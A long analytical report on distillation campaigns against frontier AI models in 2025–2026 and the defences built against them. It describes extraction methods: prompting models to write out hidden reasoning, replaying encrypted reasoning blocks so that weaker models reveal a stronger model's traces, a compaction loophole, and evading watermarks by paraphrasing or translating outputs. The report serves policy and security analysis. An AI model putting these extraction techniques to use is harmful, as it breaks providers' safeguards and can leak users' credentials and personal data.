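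A reasoning trace shows a student model the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself. For 17 × 23, a trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then adds them to get 391, demonstrates a method as well as a fact. Developers usually hide these traces, so a distiller has to get the model to write them out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The reasoning Claude writes may not match how it reached the answer, but it can still be good training data if the steps are right.

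Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that Alibaba added a fixed prompt that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply, while Moonshot and DeepSeek replayed protected reasoning in new conversations. One laboratory tried a different technique in each of more than 12,000 requests, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

The teacher can also score the student's answers during reinforcement learning, which trains the student to favor answers the teacher scores highly without copying any of the teacher's text. The student writes several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the teacher marks four answers against a list of criteria and gives them 9, 6, 6 and 3 points. One common method subtracts the average, which leaves +3, 0, 0 and −3, and training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely.

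Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude for this kind of grading. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek connected Claude to a live training run, because DeepSeek spread its access over so many accounts. DeepSeek could instead have collected the grades first and then trained its own reward model on them.

### The accusations up to February 2026

DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling his company's models to train R1. According to Lambert, the accusation was that DeepSeek had jailbroken the API to get at hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI did not say at the time how many accounts or requests were involved.

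In February 2026 three developers made further accusations. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive advantage.

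Anthropic published the most detailed report, on 23 February. The company accused three laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

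Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which open accounts under false names, sometimes with stolen API keys, and resell the access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request usually looked harmless, but distillation became apparent when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

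Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The July campaign and the September reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts and had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July.

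OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. They averaged about four per user over the two days, far too few for a per-account limit to catch. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak in activity, so only the small amount of activity in the first half of July could have contributed to the model.

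Anthropic's September report covers seven laboratories and gives totals for five:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
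| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns ran for all 92 days. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one every 100 seconds per account.

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February count, but many were not straightforward distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems.

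The relayed requests contained private data. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were going to an American company.

A laboratory can also acquire Claude's answers without sending any requests. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that log their users' conversations. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that the service was meant to collect users' exchanges with those models.

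In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked one.

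### The scale in tokens

Exchange counts are hard to interpret without knowing how long each exchange was. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together in February. That may overstate how much Claude wrote, because an agent resends its earlier history with each request. The table therefore also uses a lower assumption of 1,000 newly written tokens per exchange.

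| Exchanges reported by Anthropic | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February (150,000) | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| All three laboratories, February (16.5 million) | 16.5 billion | 165 billion | 413 billion |
| Five laboratories, September (190 million) | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.8 trillion |

For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. Even on the lowest assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield 151 billion tokens. If Alibaba discarded 90% of them, it would still have 15 billion, about three-quarters as many as in Olmo 3's dataset.

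### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the logs are private. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for its attribution. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons, which is plausible, since knowing how it recognised the accounts would help the next campaign avoid detection.

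Five companies appear in both Anthropic's September report and the government's advisory, but this overlap cannot be treated as independent confirmation because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, and OpenAI gave its July findings to the government and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Shared proxies also make attribution errors more likely. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

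Some of Anthropic's evidence may be more direct than traffic patterns. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If those conversations included the code and the results, Anthropic could see what the data was for.

The accusers also compete with these laboratories, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export controls it already supported. These interests are reasons to want the evidence published, though they don't make the accusations false.

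According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so part of that period came after both releases.

| Models on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
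| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The two Gemini models on the list also came out after R1. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product names, though the first may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. At most three of the 12 could therefore have helped train the original R1 or V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also too late for the period the agencies gave.

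The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names during 2025. In that case the list is little help in determining how DeepSeek built the R1 of January 2025. The list also leaves out o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling and the obvious source of the traces that DeepSeek allegedly took. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4o or o1, but the list is poor evidence that it did.

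The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is a little puzzling. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before K3 came out, which left time for little more than some late fine-tuning. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently an attempt that Zhipu abandoned.

In July, Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation. It told Chinese media that the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. K3 could have benefited from both a new architecture and distilled data, and only Moonshot's training records would show how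 much each contributed.

When US Commerce Department officials raised the alleged distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called the technique a standard method of AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments, a US official told Reuters. China's internet regulator and its industry ministry did not answer Reuters' requests for comment.

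### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a big campaign shows that a laboratory wanted the data, but not how much the data improved its model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

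Lambert finds the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory without its own training process for a skill can quickly gain a lot from the best model's answers. In February he thought Claude was an especially valuable teacher for agents, whereas many models could already teach mathematics. But a stronger model's answers sometimes make a student model worse, for hard-to-predict reasons, so using them well takes research.

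He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. He thought the data collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. He still didn't consider distillation crucial to these laboratories' post-training abilities.

He expects distillation to matter less mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computation, and another model's answers can't replace them. He also concludes from Chinese laboratories' published research that they are very good at reinforcement learning.

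Lambert wrote this before the September counts. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were 80 times the number he had called negligible, though an unknown share were requests DeepSeek had relayed from ordinary customers. The larger numbers weaken his case about scale, at least for DeepSeek, but don't affect the argument about reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it didn't publish the scores.

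Distillation can also substitute for scarce hardware. A laboratory that has money but too few chips can pay an American company to generate its training data, which Lambert considers much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

The most convincing test would compare the same model trained with and without the distilled data. The laboratories could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

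### Contracts, secrets and copyright

The accusers' clearest legal argument is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A laboratory that opens an account accepts those terms, even under a false name, but one that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to them. Enforcement has been selective. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers used to worry about such terms, but that nobody had taken action against the smaller developers.

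Fraud is a separate matter. Opening accounts with stolen payment cards is illegal whatever the buyer does with the answers.

Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's answers are hard to call secret because any customer can buy them, and US law generally allows people to learn how a product works by studying it. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection because developers withhold it.

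Copyright offers even weaker protection. US copyright requires a human author, so it generally doesn't cover text that a model writes by itself. Even when text is copyrighted, the protection covers its wording, not the methods or facts that a student model learns from it.

The developers also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The developers can reply that a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained from and that the distillers broke a contract. But writers make a similar complaint about competition, and many websites' terms forbid copying. One reader of Lambert's essay added that Chinese laboratories publish their models and methods, so American developers learn from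 them too.

Anthropic's other main argument is that an unauthorised copy is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In its own research, a distilled model could help achieve dangerous capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning is useful in every field.

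The argument also applies to authorised copying, because a student model that learns abilities without learning when to refuse is risky either way. Any laboratory can train its own model to refuse, but if it publishes the weights, other people can remove that training, as they can with an open model that wasn't distilled.

### Sanctions and legislation

In April 2026 the White House took up the accusations. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026).

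The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctions against them. The House China committee went further in a report, recommending that the Commerce Department treat model extraction as industrial espionage and consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. The committee also recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

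On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). In November Reuters still described distillation itself as "not illegal" and reported that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

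A US rule that took effect on 19 November may do more to slow these laboratories, although it targets computing power rather than distillation. It covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

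Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. By the end of that month it was behind schedule, and one person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. American developers were blocking distillation at the same time, so it is unclear from the delay alone whether the restrictions or the loss of distillation hurt Zhipu more.

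## Defences against distillation and how well they work, 2025–2026

The large American developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, or nothing. They hide traces mainly to keep rivals from training on them, since a trace records the approaches the model abandoned and the mistakes it corrected. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) points out that traces can also contain private data, or dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

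### How much the exact trace adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of what a student model gains from exact traces. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool-use records that customers normally see. The other also learned from the exact traces.

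After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained only on summaries. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact traces stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Perhaps exact traces mainly teach a model to reason at length, which doesn't help if it has to stop early.

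OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of offensive skills. The results support this only weakly, because the student without traces learned from material that any customer can buy, and in some settings it ended up stronger. Hiding the reasoning removes one advantage, but a distiller can still use the answers, summaries and tool calls.

### Encrypted traces that other models could read

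A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, but storing it on the provider's servers for millions of conversations costs money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returned with the next request. The customer couldn't read the block, and the server could check that nobody had altered it.

Nothing tied the block firmly to the conversation it came from. Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, which they reported in August 2026, suggest that each provider used a single key for every block. The servers accepted blocks in other sessions, from other users and often with other models:

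| Provider | Which models accepted which traces in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Every Gemini model tested accepted every other's |
| Anthropic | Every Claude model tested accepted every other's, except that only Fable 5 accepted Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models accepted one another's and those of earlier models, which accepted only their own |

An attacker could therefore take an encrypted reasoning trace from a strong model and send it to a weaker one from the same provider, and the server would decrypt it as usual. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but had given the weaker models less of this training. The researchers got the weaker models to write out the trace without having to defeat the strong model's safeguards.

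Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the extracted ones, so they compared lengths. Providers report how many reasoning tokens a model used because they charge for them. The researchers extracted traces for 120 programming problems, fed each text back to the model that had produced it, and calculated

extracted tokens / reported tokens

On most problems, the text extracted from every model tested was close in length to the token count the provider reported. If a provider reports 8,000 tokens, an extracted text of 7,900 gives a ratio of 0.99, while a 600-token summary gives 0.075. The close match is good evidence that the text was not just a summary, although a weaker model could reword some steps without changing the length much. The extracted text also included credentials and personal details that weren't in the visible input, which a model would be unlikely to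 invent.

The same flaw exposed people who had nothing to do with distillation. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Some developers had cleaned their logs before publishing them, but they couldn't check the encrypted blocks for sensitive data.

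The researchers also looked for signs that other laboratories had trained on such traces. They gave several open models 90 questions along with the first few words of an extracted trace. On some questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued the trace much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, didn't resemble Opus in this way. Panfilov and colleagues say the similarity can't establish distillation. K3 could, for instance, have picked up the style from Claude's output on the public web.

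### Binding a trace to its conversation

Tom's Hardware reported that the providers changed their APIs after the researchers privately warned them, and that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Anthropic described its first changes as short-term mitigations. In September, OpenAI correctly stressed that the people behind the July campaign hadn't broken its encryption. They didn't need to, because the server held the key and decrypted the blocks for them.

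A more lasting fix is to make each block unreadable outside its original context. Standard authenticated encryption already allows this. In one possible design, the server calculates a fingerprint of the context,

h = hash(account, model, all earlier messages)

and encrypts the trace in such a way that only a server supplying the same h can open it. When the block comes back, the server recalculates h from the new request. If the account, the model or a single earlier message has changed, the fingerprint no longer matches and decryption fails.

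OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the API links the models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

OpenAI's August repair stopped customers from replaying reasoning traces directly into other models, but it didn't apply the same restriction to compaction, in which the API compresses a long conversation into an encrypted summary. The security company Xint found that this summary could carry a strong model's reasoning to an older model, which would then repeat it. OpenAI closed the gap on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.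 The restriction has to cover every encrypted object that might contain reasoning and every route by which a model might reveal it. OpenAI now also scans the text that its models pass to outside tools, because a model could write its reasoning there.

Binding makes some ordinary work harder. Customers edit earlier messages, shorten long histories and switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task. When blocks worked everywhere, customers could do this without losing the model's reasoning. Under the new rules, they may have to pay for the model to redo it.

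### Making the visible text worse to learn from

Encryption can't protect text that customers have to read. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make that text degrade any student model trained on it while keeping the teacher model's answers correct. This resembles prediction poisoning for image classifiers, but language models offer more room for it because many wordings can lead to the same answer.

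The provider again uses a stand-in for the student, with weights w. It calculates the direction g in which a small change of these weights makes the stand-in worse at some set of tasks. For each candidate token i, it then measures

Δ_i = [log q_i(w + εg) − log q_i(w)] / ε

where q_i is the probability that the stand-in gives the token and ε is a small number. If Δ_i is positive, the token becomes more likely as the stand-in gets worse. Training on that token should therefore push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

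exp((log p_i)/τ + λΔ_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With τ = 1, three candidate words might change like this:

| Word | Teacher's probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| "then" | 0.30 | +0.5 | 0.44 |
| "perhaps" | 0.10 | +1.0 | 0.24 |

A reader would hardly notice any one of these choices, but a student model trains on thousands of them. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, described a teacher model that solved 80% of its mathematics problems. A student trained on its altered traces scored about 45%, while one trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher scored 62%.

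Even when accuracy is equal, the defence can leave customers with reasoning traces that are confusing to check. Kolter showed traces that were mostly sensible but contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a word problem about schoolchildren. A distiller may also be able to filter out these fragments, which Kolter expected would get round the defence. Later work found that adaptive students, which change how they train to suit the defence, recover much of the lost capability.

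A lossless defence would leave the probability of every answer unchanged but make the answers to repeated questions match. Take again the teacher that writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%. If 1,000 coordinated accounts ask it the same question, their answers normally reveal those proportions. The provider could instead derive its random choices from the question. Each account would still have a 70% chance of getting "big", but all 1,000 would get the same word, so together they would learn no more than one customer. This wouldn't slow a group that asks each question only once. The provider would also have to recognise reworded versions of a question, since distillers often send many variations of one prompt.

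A knowledge honeypot is meant to identify who copied a model. The provider gives suspected accounts invented facts, such as the name of a chemist who never existed, and later checks whether a rival's model repeats them. If it does, the rival probably trained on those answers or on something that quoted them. But if the provider suspects the wrong account, it gives false information to an honest customer. A distiller can also compare answers from several accounts and drop the facts that appear in only one.

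### Ten defences under the same conditions

Researchers usually test their own defence against an attack of their choice. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared defences that alter a model's outputs, using one fixed teacher and student. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested six attacks and ten defences of several kinds. Their attackers saw only text and sent 1,000 queries. In the tests of defences, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B.

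Liu and colleagues tested three defences that try to make the victim's answers less useful for training. Besides antidistillation sampling, they tested DOGe, which adjusts the victim's last layer, and Trace Rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each answer before the customer gets it. The table shows the surrogate's average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
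|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate answers to a fixed set of prompts | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitate answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learn to prefer the victim's answers to the surrogate's own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, well below the 17 that Kolter reported, and in two cases the protected answers produced a slightly better surrogate. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, because Savani and colleagues concentrated on mathematical reasoning. The defences also had little to prevent on this benchmark. In a companion test with Llama models, a surrogate that simply imitated the victim scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, so most of its ability must have come from its earlier training.

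The results of two traffic detectors depended heavily on where the attacker's questions came from. The meaning-based detector that Liu, Guo and Dong had proposed in June caught all 20 batches of generated questions but none of the 20 batches from the fixed set of prompts, most of which were real users' messages. SEAT, an older detector, caught all 20 generated batches and one fixed-set batch. A third detector, PRADA, caught no generated batches and one fixed-set batch, and it also flagged one of the four honest batches.

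These detectors probably respond more to unnatural questions than to copying itself. A laboratory that forwards its own customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, would be sending questions written by real people. To detect this, a provider would have to look at the accounts, their payments and their links to one another.

Three more defences hide a statistical watermark in the answers so that the owner can later detect it in a surrogate. One of them, Radioactivity, reports a p-value, the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if there is no watermark. The p-value was 0.00000003 for a surrogate trained on watermarked answers to generated questions, but it was almost exactly the same for a surrogate trained on answers without the watermark. An owner who relied on the p-value could therefore accuse a developer whose model was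 not trained on watermarked answers.

The tenth defence, DuFFin, compares models' answers to a set of test questions, without any watermark. It should rank copies of the victim above other models, but it got only two of 12 comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. It rated Qwen's own assistant of the same generation most similar to the victim. This may be partly a weakness of the test, since a close relative of the victim isn't a very fair example of an unrelated model.

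Liu and colleagues then tried two ways of evading the watermarks. They had one program paraphrase the victim's answers, and another translate them into French and back, before training a surrogate on the result. For Radioactivity, they obtained these figures:

| Training data | p-value | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a watermark | 0.90 | 58.3% |
| Watermarked answers | 0.31 | 58.1% |
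| Watermarked answers, paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% |
| Watermarked answers, translated and back | 0.80 | 48.6% |

Rewriting moved the result towards that of an unmarked surrogate, but the p-value before rewriting was 0.31, which was already no evidence of copying. The other two watermarks left no usable signal either. The benchmark therefore gives no example of a watermark that survives rewriting. Rewriting did lower the surrogate's accuracy, by almost ten points for translation into French and back but only two for a paraphrase.

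Rewriting the victim model's answers doesn't help an attacker evade a traffic detector, which examines the questions before the model answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting defeats antidistillation sampling and the two related methods, but it might well remove the odd fragments that Kolter described.

### The developers' own results

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers took by about 90% to 99%. It had restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts and added a two-stage classifier to recognise extraction attempts. It also banned persistent abusers, capped their usage and charged for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic often banned the accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

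In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This doesn't show that they collected fewer ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. The range is also wide, since a 90% reduction lets through ten times as much as a 99% reduction. Cutting the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September by 90% would leave 19 million, more than the total it had reported in February.

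Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and better defences give distillers a reason to disguise what they do. Suppose that distillers used to take 110 units of data, of which Anthropic detected 100. After the new safeguards it detects five, while the disguised part grows from 10 to 30:

| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Undetected | 10 | 30 | none |
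| Total | 110 | 35 | 68% |

Anthropic would report a 95% reduction in good faith, but the true reduction would be 68%, or 86% if the undetected part didn't grow.

OpenAI's November figures come from a laboratory test in which automated attackers adapted their approach to the system's replies. The figures combine results from six attacking models.

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
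|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This kind of test avoids Anthropic's counting problem because OpenAI knows about every attempt. But it shows only how well the system resists the methods those six models came up with, not how much reasoning real distillers obtain.

Even a low success rate can yield many traces in a large campaign. If each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI recorded on two days in July had been one attempt to obtain an earlier trace, a rate of 54.0% would have yielded about 8,600 traces and a rate of 0.2% about 32. That is a large improvement while the rate holds, but distillers can test many techniques and scale up the few that work, as one laboratory did with Claude. With one reliable method, they could succeed far more often than 0.2% of the time until OpenAI noticed it.

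No outsider has checked either company's figures. The closest to independent tests are outside researchers' studies of particular flaws, and their results are mixed. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't repeat their attack after the repairs, but Xint found a way round OpenAI's repairs. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic itself doesn't know how long its safeguards will resist new techniques.

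### Moving to another provider

A distiller who can't get Claude's reasoning can go to another company. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays claims from The Information's sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences the two laboratories considered looser. They then allegedly relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

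The report rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs, account records or training data that would confirm it. Neither laboratory nor OpenAI had confirmed the allegations when IBTimes UK wrote about them. The report is plausible, since attackers in OpenAI's own test recovered earlier reasoning from GPT-6 Astra more than half the time under its original safeguards. OpenAI has also said it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation. But that activity had already risen sharply in the summer, before Anthropic announced its results, so it doesn't show that distillers moved from one company to the other.

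If the report is right, Anthropic's reduction is real, but the reduction across the industry is much smaller. Providers can limit such moves by warning one another, as the largest have begun to do. Cloud companies that host the same models also need the protection. In September OpenAI was still working to give its partners' services the same safeguards as its own.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the copies worse. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. A laboratory would probably pay much more for its data to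 avoid falling that far behind.

### What honest users and researchers lose

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the software developer Andrew O'Shei objects that customers need the traces to supervise agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who sees it can stop the agent before it deletes anything. A summary may leave that sign out. Another drawback of secrecy is that developers couldn't see the credentials they were publishing, which Panfilov and colleagues found.

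The provider could show full traces only to customers whose identity it has verified. Identity checks would also make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts, but they would exclude people without suitable documents, people in countries the provider doesn't serve, and people with good reason to stay anonymous. A well-funded laboratory could still hire someone who passes the check.

Classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Anthropic gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but because nearly all requests are honest, false positives can still make up a large share of blocked requests. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 990 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also block 999 honest requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be honest. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests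 even when Claude produces no answer. This makes repeated probing expensive for a distiller, but honest customers may also be charged when their requests are wrongly blocked.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic to defend against distillation, and that these defences might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue.

Academic and open-source developers depend on distillation too. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that his team at the research institute Ai2 distilled its open Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, whose post-training data is also public, were distilled largely from Chinese open models. A provider that blocks every account whose traffic looks like someone collecting training data would also stop some of this work. Researchers could still distill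 open models, many of which come from the Chinese laboratories that the restrictions are meant to slow down.
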